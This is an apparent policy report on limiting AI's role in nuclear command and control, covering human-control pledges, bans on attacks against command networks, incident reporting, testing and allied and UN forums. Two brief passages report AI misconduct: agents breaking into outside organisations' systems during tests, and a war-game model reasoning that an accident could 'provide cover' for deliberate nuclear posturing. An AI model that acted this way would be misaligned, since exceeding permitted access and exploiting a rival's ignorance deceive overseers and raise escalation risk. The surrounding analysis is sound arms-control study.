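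States could get around this by agreeing on things that outsiders have some chance of seeing. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to give up postures that call for a prompt counterattack. If that meant storing warheads away from their missiles, inspectors could check a storage site far more easily than a computer program. But SIPRI finds that states with launch-on-warning postures seem to be growing more committed to them. Su and colleagues also suggest learning from the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, in which 30 countries, with and without nuclear weapons, study how to build confidence in compliance when they cannot share secrets.

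### A ban on AI-initiated attacks on command networks

States could separately agree that AI must never start an attack on another state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks, because a promise about launch decisions does not protect the networks those decisions depend on. Such an attack could lead to nuclear retaliation, since several nuclear powers say they might answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. SIPRI cites the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which considered a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", and a 2022 North Korean law that leaves room for pre-emptive nuclear use.

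Taken strictly, the word "initiated" covers only attacks that software begins without a human order. Governments should find this easy to accept, since none of them wants a program to start a war. Such an attack is also plausible, as OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

However, a strict ban would miss the attacks that have most alarmed specialists, because people ordered them. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Kimball counts this as an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure, while SIPRI describes the air base as the target but is concerned about how close it was to the command centres. People also ordered Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian early-warning radars.

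States could instead ban all AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but some may want to keep the option because left-of-launch operations, which aim to stop missiles before they are fired, depend on it. SIPRI thinks even US allies without nuclear weapons, such as Japan, may look for ways to disrupt an enemy's command networks as they lose confidence in American protection. A ban that only nuclear-armed states joined would not restrain these allies.

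To make the ban precise, a government would also have to name the satellites and networks it wants others to leave alone, which would give them a list of targets. Many of these systems also serve conventional forces, so an enemy would suspect the government of using the list to shield ordinary military assets. The ban could describe types of system without naming any, but then an attacker might hit a protected system without realising it was protected.

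Usually only the victim would notice a breach, and it might not want to reveal how it did. It would also struggle to tell whether a program or an officer had started the intrusion. According to SIPRI, American and Chinese experts have pointed out that a third party might also attack to provoke a conflict. A more workable rule would make each state responsible for anything its software does to another's command network. The victim would still have to identify the state behind the attack, but it wouldn't have to prove that no person had ordered it.

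### What counts as an incident

Su and colleagues suggest that states could eventually set up risk-reduction centres for AI incidents. Their staff would need to know which events to report. A definition based on cause, such as any malfunction of military AI, would not help them much, because software fails often and most failures would not interest a rival. Governments also lack a common vocabulary for AI, and engineers may need weeks to determine whether AI caused an incident.

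Starting from the effect would be more practical. States could report any unintended event that a rival might detect and mistake for a hostile act, if software may have played a part. Examples include an underwater drone that strays into foreign waters, a false alarm that puts missile units on higher alert, and an AI agent that enters another country's military network. The government responsible could say at once that it had not intended the event, and explain the cause later.

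Governments may not want to be so open about accidents. In Payne's simulation, 86 percent of the games had at least one accident, and some models tried to take advantage of theirs. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned that an accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing because its rival did not know about it. This was only a game, but a real government could see an advantage in keeping a rival uncertain. It could also pass off a deliberate probe as a software fault. If rivals suspected this, they would stop believing honest reports.

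A useful report on an event that other states can see needs only the time, the place and an assurance that it was unintended. Rivals could check the time and place against their own radar and satellite data, but they would have to decide for themselves whether to believe the assurance. An alarm that nobody outside the warning centre could see is more sensitive. Sharing the details would help other countries avoid the same fault, but it would also expose a weakness in the system. States will probably share such details only with close allies, if at all, and nobody else could discover that they had concealed an incident.

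### Shared testing and firebreaks

States can compare how they test AI without sharing the systems. Su and colleagues propose that like-minded states begin with national standards for testing AI that bears on nuclear decisions and common methods for red teaming, in which testers simulate an attack on the system, and exchange results later. Perry World House (2026), a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the commercial origins of AI make this easier because the standards and testing practices are already partly public. An agreement could refer to them without touching on classified programmes.

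This should work better for some systems than others. Researchers can test commercial language models openly, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control scenarios as well as escalation. Such tests are relevant to planning tools built on similar models. Warning systems have to be tested on sensor data that militaries keep secret, so governments could share little beyond the test procedure. They might agree to feed the software corrupted data and record how often operators accept a wrong answer. Foreign engineers could judge whether the procedure was sound, but they could not confirm that a system had passed.

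Kimball also wants technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", blocks in a command system that prevent AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. One block might stop warning software from raising the alert level until a different type of sensor had confirmed the attack. Another might prevent a planning tool from sending anything to launch crews. The European Leadership Network uses the word more broadly, for any solution that could prevent the worst harms of AI in nuclear operations. Its project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab will test a set of proposals in tabletop exercises for the United States, then ask experts whether the proposals would suit other nuclear powers.

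Unlike a human in the loop, an automatic block works even when the people on duty are tired or trust the screen too much. But an enemy who knew exactly how it worked might trigger it to delay retaliation. Governments could safely disclose what a block is meant to prevent, but probably not how it does so, and outsiders could not check that it was switched on.

### Whether AI changes too fast for agreements

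Negotiations take years, and AI may be quite different by the time they end. Su and colleagues warn that limits based on a system's technical characteristics could quickly go out of date. Kimball's editorial quotes leading technologists who warned in July 2026 that they could be "close to automating AI research", which would speed up development further.

Perry World House argues that people often overstate this obstacle. How fast AI advances matters less, it says, than how fast armed forces can absorb it, because they gain little from a new capability until they have worked it into training, doctrine and routine. On this view, an agreement reached now would govern capabilities that change over years rather than months.

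This argument is persuasive for the command chain. American NC3 has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, and nobody will replace them all each time a better model appears. There are signs of faster adoption in supporting tasks. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission, though he was talking about analysing large data streams, which need not involve launch decisions. The argument is weaker for attacks on command networks. A military that adopts AI slowly is still exposed to the newest hacking tools, which criminals and other outsiders can use without needing a doctrine.

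The wording of an agreement also affects how long it lasts. A rule that only a person may authorise a launch applies to this year's software and to whatever replaces it. Su and colleagues recommend combining lasting principles like this with system-specific measures that states would keep updating.

But governments may not use the time that slow adoption gives them. Perry World House accepts that states want to stay flexible while they are still adopting a technology, and cites Justin Key Canfil's *The Opacity Trap* (2026), an article on why states wait to govern emerging technologies. A military that doesn't yet know which uses of AI will prove valuable has good reason not to give any of them up. It may put off an agreement until it knows, which could take years, and by then it could have built AI into systems that are expensive to change. Reporting visible accidents and comparing test methods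 would rule out few of its options, so these subjects are easier to start with. The broad reading of human control would restrict it more, because it might have to give up a planning tool before finding out how well it worked.

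## Talks among the United States, Britain, France and their allies

On 29 July 2022, three days before that year's NPT conference opened, France, Britain and the United States promised in a working paper to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. The paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (UN document NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70), does not mention AI, so the promise covers any machine in the command chain. The three countries call the promise "consistent with long-standing policy".

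In another clause, the three countries say they continue to set up procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". If they took this clause seriously, they would give leaders any time that faster software saves. But the paper doesn't specify how much time is sufficient, and it leaves in place the American option of launching on warning, which gives a president only minutes to decide.

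The paper is less useful on other subjects states might discuss. In it, the three countries promise "persistent positive control" of the weapons to prevent accidents, and they offer to help create secure communication channels between the capitals of all five nuclear-weapon states. The paper does not cover software testing or attacks on another state's command network. The three countries offered these practices for the whole conference to endorse. Four years later, similar wording on human control was added to the conference drafts and then removed.

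### What each country has promised

The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 made essentially the same promise as the joint paper, but the next administration can replace a posture review. The principle of "positive human actions" is in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which only Congress can repeal. If the Trump administration abandoned the 2022 policy, the law would preserve only the part of the American pledge about executing decisions.

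Allies still treat the broader pledge as valid. At the 2026 conference, the European Union welcomed the commitment by France, the United States and Britain, including its wording on informing a decision. The EU's statement does not bind the Trump administration, which has already moved away from another part of the 2022 paper. The United States said in that paper that it was committed to bringing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty into force, but Flatoff and Kimball report that American delegates tried to remove language supporting the treaty from the 2026 conference draft. The human-control clause may be safer, since it restricts nothing the Pentagon is known to want, but the test-ban example shows that an American commitment from 2022 is weak evidence of American policy now.

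Britain made its own promise in the Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy on AI, which said the ministry would keep human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, however it uses AI in strategic systems. The joint paper goes further, because the British promise emphasizes political authority and doesn't mention warning data or military advice.

The joint paper is the best source for France's position. French officials talk more about who controls the weapons than about what machines may do. Under its new policy of "forward deterrence", France works more closely with European partners on nuclear matters, but it told the 2026 conference that it does not share the final decision, its planning or its execution. A partner country would therefore have no automatic right to learn whether French planners use AI.

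None of these pledges is a treaty. The Arms Control Association has suggested that all five nuclear-weapon states negotiate a binding declaration on human control, along with best practices for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear and other military systems.

### NATO's Nuclear Planning Group

Allies can tell each other things they would not put in a UN working paper. NATO's main forum for this is the Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers discuss the alliance's nuclear policy. A group of senior national officials, chaired by the United States, prepares their work. Every NATO member takes part except France, which stayed out even after it rejoined the alliance's military command in 2009 because it wants to keep its nuclear decisions entirely national. Britain's weapons are also under national control, but the UK government's *Statement by the United Kingdom on UK-France nuclear policy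 and cooperation* describes them as "declared to the defence of NATO". The Nuclear Planning Group therefore includes only two of the three countries that submitted the 2022 paper.

A 1964 agreement among NATO members allows the United States to share atomic information that its allies need for defence planning, training, assessing an enemy's nuclear capabilities and making delivery systems compatible with American weapons. It does not give them weapon designs. Ministers could probably discuss how a planning tool ranks options without going beyond these purposes, although the United States would still decide how much to reveal.

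NATO says that a nuclear mission by the alliance would need explicit political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, as well as national authorisation. Consulting some 30 governments takes time, and if software speeds up military planning, officers may see this consultation as the slowest step and press to shorten it. The members could agree in advance how long they need and what information they must see. The group meets in private, so ministers may have discussed AI even if their communiqué doesn't mention it.

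### Japan and South Korea

The United States also consults Asian allies on extended deterrence, its promise to defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary. Tokyo hosted the latest round with Japan on 8–9 June 2026. *Japan seeks US dialogue with China, Russia* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed the modernisation of American nuclear forces, Japan's defence policy, China's build-up and North Korea. It does not list AI as a subject. The discussion of modernisation could have included AI, since the American programme covers command systems as well as missiles, but the term is too broad for outsiders to tell.

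The consultations with South Korea are closer to operations. In 2023 the two governments created a Nuclear Consultative Group, where officials and officers plan how South Korean conventional forces would support an American nuclear operation. The NPT's ban on transferring control of nuclear weapons does not stop the two militaries from explaining how their software works together. If a South Korean system picked out targets and passed them to American planners, it would inform a nuclear decision, and keeping the promise in the 2022 paper would depend partly on software from a country that never signed it. The two allies would need to agree on who checks that information. The group works in secret, and its public statements do not reliably show whether they have agreed.

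### Nuclear laboratories, Paris and AUKUS

Britain and the United States have the widest legal freedom to talk. Under their Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, they exchange nuclear material, weapon components and classified information on nuclear weapon design, defence plans and submarine reactors. Scientists from the British and American weapons laboratories meet in joint working groups under senior officials from both countries. In 2024 the two governments amended the agreement so that its provisions on transferring material no longer need periodic renewal. Because of this arrangement, Su and colleagues thought the two countries might share audits of the data behind nuclear AI when others would not. However, the working groups consist largely of warhead specialists, so governments would have to bring in experts on warning systems and command networks. Their discussions of AI would normally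 be classified.

Britain and France have a newer channel, the Nuclear Steering Group, which the British Cabinet Office and the French presidency co-chair. Senior officials and military personnel attended its meeting in London in late 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under North* (2026) reports that Britain had taken part in a French airborne nuclear exercise, and that the two countries would expand technical cooperation and begin using each other's trials facilities. They already share a laboratory called EPURE, where they test the physics of warheads without a nuclear explosion. The statement does not mention AI, but the same people could compare procedures for testing warning software. The two governments have already overcome some of the usual objections by agreeing to share trials facilities.

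French and American officials met in Paris on 9 March 2026, with Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, leading the American delegation. Quesada (2026), in *State Department Releases U.S.-France Nuclear Dialogue Joint Statement*, quotes the two delegations as saying they had "extensive talks on all nuclear related issues". Those issues could include AI in nuclear command, but the statement isn't evidence that anyone raised it.

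The White House's *Joint Statement by the United States, France, and the United Kingdom* describes consultations among senior officials from the White House, the Élysée and the Cabinet Office, but these were about keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. Since 2009, the think tank CSIS has run unofficial (Track 2) talks on nuclear policy with a British and a French institute. The participants publish consensus statements, so they could draft definitions of terms such as "human control" for the governments to consider.

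AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, does the most open work on military AI of any of these groups, but it is not a forum on nuclear weapons. Australia has none, and the submarines it will receive are nuclear-powered but carry conventional weapons. The AI work is separate from the submarine programme and belongs to a part of AUKUS that covers advanced technology, in which defence officials, scientists and companies from the three countries take part.

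One of its projects still affects nuclear forces. In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that their patrol aircraft would use common AI algorithms to process data from sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines. Russia and China keep some of their nuclear missiles on submarines, and a tool that finds attack submarines faster may also help find those carrying missiles. The partners could discuss how a rival might view this without sharing nuclear secrets.

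### Can allies agree?

Supporters of holding talks among allies first expect the allies to agree on definitions and tests sooner than rivals would. They also expect that this agreement would make the allies' conduct more predictable, and that rivals would notice and respond.

The allies are good at agreeing on wording. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that in April 2026 NATO's 32 members said they "strongly encourage the United States' pursuit of multilateral strategic stability". The G7, which includes Japan, used the same phrase, and Japan repeated it almost word for word in June. But there are real differences behind the shared wording. When France spoke for itself at the NPT conference, it supported the American proposal for talks only "on an equitable basis", because its arsenal and Britain's are far smaller than those of the other three. It would be harder to agree on which actions are "critical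 to informing" a nuclear decision, because each government would have to check the definition against its own command system and might find that it had already automated one of those actions.

Testing is a more promising subject for talks, because the British and American laboratories have compared secret technical work for more than 60 years and Britain and France are extending the practice. Attacks on command networks are a less promising subject, because allies that want to keep the option of disabling missiles before launch might agree not to discuss it.

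### Predictable to whom?

An agreement among allies makes them more predictable to each other, but a rival can only judge them by what they publish, and most of what they could usefully agree on would be secret. If Britain and the United States secretly agreed on a two-sensor rule for nuclear alerts, they would reduce the risk of a false alarm. But this would not reassure Russia, which would keep planning for the system it feared the two countries had.

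The three countries could publish the rule and keep the technical details secret. The 2022 paper partly does this by promising openness about nuclear policy, doctrine and modernisation plans. But openness conflicts with what some of them want from deterrence. At their London meeting, British and French officials praised forward deterrence partly because it "further complicated the calculus of potential adversaries". A government that values uncertainty about when it would use nuclear weapons may find it hard to be clear about how it would reach the decision. In principle, it could be vague about its red lines and precise about its safeguards. In practice, the same officials would have to decide what to publish about both, and they are used to secrecy.

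### Do rivals respond?

The best evidence that the allies' example influences other states comes from China. In talks with the United States in November 2024, two years after the American pledge, it agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such an agreement, call it a valuable first step. But China was interested in the subject before the three allies published their paper. In January 2022 Fu Cong, who ran arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states discuss "even AI and other emerging technologies", according to The Japan Times (2022). In 2024 China may have been following the allies' example or pursuing its own idea. Russia seems not to have been influenced, since it told the 2026 conference that a reference to human control was unnecessary.

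The three countries tried again in their joint statement of 21 May 2026, the day before the NPT conference failed. They urged all five nuclear-weapon states to hold multilateral talks on strategic stability and adopt "concrete risk reduction measures". The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* quotes the examples they gave, which were a system for notifying others of missile and space launches, and better monitoring of nuclear tests. Neither concerns AI, although the three had a common position on it and the conference president dropped the human-control clause from his draft that same day. (The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) dates the testing proposal to 1 May, so the three may have been repeating themselves.)

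China had said three weeks earlier that it had no interest in such talks. In August the United States, Britain and France joined 38 other governments in calling for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the missile's class and planned path. In July, China had notified several Pacific nations only hours before a missile test. Gokce (2026), in *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*, reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected the call and said that his country's goodwill in giving notice "should not be hijacked by geopolitical calculations". According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, China's voluntary notices suggest that it sees some value in the practice. China was apparently willing to do part of what the group wanted, but did not want to appear to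 be obeying it. It might also quietly adopt parts of an allied standard for AI while denouncing the document.

The allies themselves undermined the test-monitoring proposal. In May they endorsed the standard that no state should carry out a nuclear test of any yield. In October the American mission at the UN called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", and diplomats described an American official's presentation there as confrontational. A rival that had taken the joint statement seriously would have wondered whether it reflected American policy.

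In November 2026 the United States, China and Russia announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They set out no steps, and neither their summit nor the planned dialogue included Britain or France. The European Council on Foreign Relations expects Britain and France to be reluctant to take part, but suggests that their participation might help win China's cooperation.

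### When coordination looks like a threat

Rivals have some reason to see allied talks as coordination against them. The 2022 paper accuses Russia of an "unlawful war of aggression" in its first paragraph, before it discusses human control. NATO criticised both Russia and China in a statement that also called for strategic stability. In a joint statement of May 2025, published by China's Foreign Ministry, Russia and China called on nuclear-weapon states to reject a "Cold War mentality". CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, summarised their complaints about the military activities of "certain nuclear-weapon states". A government that already sees the three allies as a bloc is unlikely to treat their document as neutral advice on software.

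The allies could put their technical standards in a separate document that condemned nobody and invited others to comment. A government determined to object would still do so, but others could more easily adopt the standards without appearing to accept blame. The allies can hardly avoid coordinating, because their forces already work together, but they can choose whether to publish anything a rival could use.

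A more basic objection is that the danger comes from crises between rivals, not between allies such as Britain and France, and talks among allies leave out the governments whose fears matter most. This objection is right about deliberate attacks and about misread intentions, which only contact with the rival can clear up. It is less convincing about accidents, which can start inside an alliance. The radar at Fylingdales in northern England, for example, is part of the American network for detecting missile attacks. If software there misread an object in orbit as a warhead, the error could reach Washington within minutes. Russia would then face the consequences of a mistake that Britain and the United States could have prevented between themselves.

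## Cross-regional groups: the Stockholm Initiative, the NPDI and CEND

Several of the allies that consult Washington in private also belong to groups with countries outside any Western alliance. The Stockholm Initiative and the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (NPDI) consist entirely of states without nuclear weapons. Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), which the United States started, brought states with and without nuclear weapons into the same talks. All three work between NPT conferences, but the Stockholm Initiative and the NPDI also submit working papers to the treaty's meetings.

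### The Stockholm Initiative

Sweden launched the Stockholm Initiative in 2019. Its 14 members are Argentina, Canada, Ethiopia, Finland, Germany, Japan, Jordan, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Nine of them are under American nuclear protection, seven through NATO, while Kazakhstan has close security ties with Russia. The group described itself as "a diverse cross-regional coalition" in a joint statement to the 2026 conference, but its membership is less balanced than that suggests.

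Paul and Ingram (2023) write in *Nuclear Diplomacy Crossroads* that the Stockholm Initiative stood out because it worked at the level of foreign ministers and used "stepping stones", small early steps on the existing disarmament agenda that members offered the nuclear powers for discussion. Officials from nuclear-weapon states told a roundtable that this had helped restore cooperation after the dispute over the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Ingram designed the approach with a Swedish diplomat, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

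The group split in 2022 over Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Most members wanted to condemn it in their opening statement to that year's NPT conference. Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and Indonesia thought this would compromise the group's neutrality and left their names off the statement. Sweden and Finland had also applied to join NATO, and some participants in the roundtables thought this had hurt the group's credibility with Russia, China and many non-aligned states. Paul and Ingram recommended recruiting countries such as Malaysia and giving a leading role to non-European members that are not under NATO's nuclear protection. Sweden and Finland have since joined NATO, and Indonesia is no longer on the list of members.

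Members don't have to support everything the group produces. Argentina co-sponsored the paper on emerging technologies in 2025 but did not sponsor the Stockholm Initiative's *Steps to strengthen negative security assurances to non-nuclear-weapon States* (2025), which concerns promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

### The 2025 paper on emerging technologies

The Stockholm Initiative's main work on AI is *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), a five-page paper that its members submitted to the preparatory committee that April. The members acknowledge that managing new technologies does not directly implement Article VI, the treaty's disarmament clause, and claim only that it can play "a supportive role".

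The paper covers three sources of risk. AI could lead officials to misread events because of design flaws, biased data, misuse, or how it interacts with an ongoing conflict. Hackers could feed false warning signals into a command network and convince leaders that an attack is imminent. Anti-satellite weapons could disable the satellites that provide early warning and secure communications. Most specialists would agree with all of this, but members don't say which risk worries them most.

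They also see benefits. AI could search satellite and sensor data for signs of treaty violations, flag anomalies for international nuclear inspectors, and simulate the effects of different arms reductions. Remote sensors that transmit data in real time could reduce the need for on-site inspections. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* describes the paper as one of a few attempts within the NPT to broaden the discussion beyond risks.

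Some of the requests are for every NPT member, and these would be inexpensive and easy to meet. The group wants governments to learn more about the risks and benefits, discuss how AI could help the International Atomic Energy Agency, explore technologies for verifying disarmament, and fund education and training, especially for younger people and underrepresented communities. It also asks them to uphold the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

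The requests to the nuclear-weapon states are more demanding. On human control, the group asks them to make or repeat a commitment covering "decisions to use nuclear weapons", which is the narrow reading. Elsewhere the paper refers to decisions that "could lead to" nuclear use, and to decisions about deploying the weapons. The group welcomes both the 2022 pledge by France, Britain and the United States, which also covers the information behind a decision, and the narrower American-Chinese statement of 2024. Including both readings lets members support human control without agreeing on how much of the decision process it should cover, but it gives a nuclear power no reason to accept the broad one.

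The group is bolder on command networks, asking the nuclear-weapon states to refrain from "any attacks or interference" in other states' nuclear command, control and communications. This would cover attacks whether people order them or software starts them, and "interference" might even cover espionage. But the paper does not specify which systems would be off limits.

The paper asks states to report regularly on what they are doing about risks from emerging technologies, which could give other governments a reason to ask about past failures. It proposes no procedure for reporting an AI incident. It also encourages nuclear-weapon states to conduct "fail-safe reviews", independent national checks of whether their weapons and related systems are safe, secure and reliable. Members would welcome conversations about these checks between states with and without nuclear weapons. A government could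 explain who conducted its review and what kinds of failure they looked for, while keeping the findings secret.

Finally, the group wants the five nuclear-weapon states to use their own meetings to reach a common understanding of how new technologies affect command systems, and also to discuss this with other states. Its members accept, in effect, that they will be excluded from the most sensitive discussions.

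### The NPDI and its 2026 recommendations

Australia and Japan launched the NPDI in 2010. Its other members are Canada, Chile, Germany, Mexico, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Poland, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands also belong to the Stockholm Initiative. At least seven of the NPDI's 12 members rely on American nuclear protection.

The NPDI holds ministerial meetings, makes joint statements and writes detailed papers on long-running NPT issues. According to *Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (NPDI)* (2025), a page by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, its four papers for the 2025 preparatory meeting were about transparency, disarmament education, nuclear testing and a ban on producing material for weapons, but not technology.

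The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's 14-page *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (March 2026) does not mention AI. The closest item, in a list of risk-reduction measures, is "minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". Members say they based the document largely on their earlier papers, which probably explains the omission better than any objection to the subject. One member, Mexico, supported language on human control at the conference a few weeks later.

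Some of the recommendations could still be useful for AI. The NPDI wants nuclear-armed members of the treaty to set up risk-reduction centres and crisis-proof communication lines, agree on notifications, and reduce the entanglement of nuclear and conventional weapons. For example, a state whose underwater drone strayed into foreign waters could use a crisis communication line whether the cause was software or a broken rudder.

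The NPDI is also more specific than the Stockholm Initiative about how to question the nuclear powers. It wants them to publish their doctrines and report at least twice in each review cycle, using a standard form. At least one preparatory session would set aside time for these reports and for questions from other members. The proposed form covers warheads, missiles, material for weapons and risk-reduction measures. To cover AI, members would only have to add an entry on software in warning and planning systems, though a government could leave it blank.

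### CEND

The first Trump administration announced CEND in 2018 and said its meetings would address the security problems that may prevent disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *CEND Working Groups Discuss Disarmament* (2021). Participants divided the work among three subgroups, which experts from outside government facilitated. Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, said in his speech *From “Planning” to “Doing”* (2020) that participants generally limited the discussions to representatives of national governments.

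CEND's main strength was its membership. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Opatowski, 2026), a survey for UNIDIR, notes that CEND's third subgroup included officials from nuclear-weapon states, states without nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. Neither the Stockholm Initiative nor the NPDI includes a nuclear-armed state. In CEND, an official could, at least in principle, have asked someone who knew how a government checks its missile warnings.

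The third subgroup published its conclusions on interim risk-reduction measures in 2024. A slide in Pugwash's *Practical Steps Towards Nuclear Disarmament* (2025) groups the measures as political and doctrinal (such as promising not to use nuclear weapons first), strategic (such as reductions and nuclear safety), and operational. The participants never approved the conclusions by consensus, so a government that took part can deny having agreed to any of them. For the same reason, Opatowski cites the conclusions only to support proposals that states have made elsewhere.

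It is unclear whether CEND still meets. Its last known results date from 2024. A paper on risk reduction that the United States co-sponsored in April 2025 mentions CEND as a place where states have discussed the subject, but does not attribute any of the recent meetings it lists to CEND. In its March 2026 recommendations, the NPDI also credited CEND with drawing attention to risk reduction, but did not mention any plans. CEND may have lapsed, or governments may be meeting without announcing it. The United States could revive the format fairly easily, since Trump is president again and his administration wants multilateral talks on strategic stability.

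### The push for a risk-reduction framework

Switzerland led the Stockholm Initiative's work on risk reduction and later helped build a wider coalition. Interested states met in Stockholm, Geneva and New York during 2024 and again in Geneva in March 2025. The meetings led to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Reducing the risk of nuclear conflict* (2025), a working paper from 17 governments, including the United States, Britain and France.

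The sponsors called on states, especially the nuclear powers, to avoid inflammatory rhetoric, keep their missiles aimed away from other countries, exchange data and notifications, and maintain reliable crisis communications. They also asked for a better understanding of "potentially disruptive new technologies", without naming AI, and wanted states without nuclear weapons to take part in that work. Their request for procedures that give leaders more time to decide may be more useful, because it addresses a danger of AI without requiring a definition of AI.

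UNODA lists another paper from multiple states, dated 4 March 2026 and also called "Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Conflict". Fachinotti (2026), speaking for Switzerland at the conference on 27 April, said the paper contained many of the points his government wanted in the final document. He also promised to return to the implications of AI later in the discussions and announced a joint statement by more than 40 states.

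The statement had 50 supporters when Switzerland delivered it on 5 May. France and Britain were among them. Russia and China were not, and neither was the United States, although it had co-sponsored the 2025 paper. Ireland and Mexico signed, although their New Agenda Coalition later objected to the emphasis on "strategic risk reduction" in the conference's last text. The wording probably helped, since Switzerland's *Joint Statement on Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Conflict* (2026) calls risk reduction a complement to disarmament and "not a substitute". The statement does not mention AI. A general appeal was easier for 50 governments to sign, but the conference president, Do Hung Viet, could not infer from their signatures that all 50 cared about AI.

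Viet included much of what the coalition wanted in his early drafts, then replaced firm requests with voluntary ones in Rev.3. Elbahtimy notes that Viet also added that there are "no one-size-fits-all measures", which undercut the idea of a standard framework. Viet did meet a Swiss request by moving the principle that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" to the first operative paragraph. But the five nuclear-weapon states had already endorsed that principle in January 2022, so the move required no new concession from them.

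Switzerland, Ireland and New Zealand had also asked for regular, in-person discussion of the nuclear powers' national reports. Viet included this in Rev.3, and Elbahtimy considers it the most concrete part of the draft. The coalition had therefore got detailed language into a negotiating text, but it could not make the nuclear powers accept that language or save any of it when the conference failed over Iran.

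### Keeping the subject alive until 2028

Wording from a failed conference can be reused. The phrase "potentially disruptive new technologies" was in the 2022 draft that Russia blocked, and it reappeared in both the 17-state paper of 2025 and the NPDI's recommendations of 2026. The groups could likewise resubmit the 2026 language on human control when the preparatory committee meets in Vienna in 2028. They would also need to update it, which the NPDI did not do when it repeated the 2022 phrase, which doesn't mention AI.

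Members can also pay for technical work. The Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, all in the Stockholm Initiative, support the UNIDIR programme that produced Opatowski's survey of more than 100 official documents. She found that states still have no common understanding of what risk reduction includes, and that some, such as Egypt, Iran and South Africa, fear it could distract from disarmament. Switzerland also sponsored a series of UNIDIR events before the conference, including one in February on the theme of UNIDIR's *Nuclear risk reduction at the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026). A workshop on fail-safe reviews would be a sensible next step, because engineers could compare review methods using a fictional command system.

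Paul and Ingram doubt that the NPT is the best place for substantive negotiations on disruptive technologies, and they recommend a special UN session on disarmament instead. The General Assembly can at least adopt a resolution over the objections of a few states. The groups' member governments can take a text they have drafted to both forums.

Asking the nuclear powers for explanations is harder, because these groups have no right to inspect classified systems and cannot tell whether an answer is complete. Germany or Japan may learn more through private consultations with the United States, but couldn't pass classified details on to Ethiopia or Jordan. If the Stockholm Initiative publicly questioned only the United States, Britain and France because they were most likely to reply, it would learn nothing about the Russian or Chinese systems that worry many of its members.

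The groups cannot bind the nuclear powers, but their members can make commitments of their own. The Stockholm Initiative asks only nuclear-weapon states to stop attacking command networks, although countries without nuclear weapons can attack them too. The 14 members could pledge not to attack these networks without waiting for 2028 or for anyone's consent. Japan and South Korea, which are within range of North Korean missiles, would be giving up an option they might want in a war.

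## Open forums on military AI: the REAIM summits, the US-led declaration and the General Assembly

The Stockholm Initiative and the NPDI can agree on a text only among their own members, but other forums reach many more governments. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have each hosted a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit ends with a document that governments may endorse. The United States drew up a declaration on military AI and invited others to sign it. At the UN General Assembly, all 193 members have a vote, and a majority can adopt a resolution even if every nuclear-armed state objects. None of these documents is legally binding.

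In 2022, France, Britain and the United States pledged to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge has since come up in all three forums, where governments dropped it from one text, included it in another and quoted it in a third.

### The American declaration

The first REAIM summit met in The Hague on 15–16 February 2023. Its Call to Action stressed compliance with the law, and Su and colleagues do not count it among the few documents that deal directly with AI in nuclear weapons. On the summit's second day, the United States published a draft of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which included the 2022 wording on human control.

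By November, when the United States opened the declaration for other states to endorse, it had removed the sentence on nuclear weapons. American officials had consulted their allies and found that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". They did not say who had doubts or why. A government that wants to ban nuclear weapons may not want to endorse a sentence about how to decide on using them, and an ally that depends on American nuclear protection may prefer to discuss the matter in private. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration.

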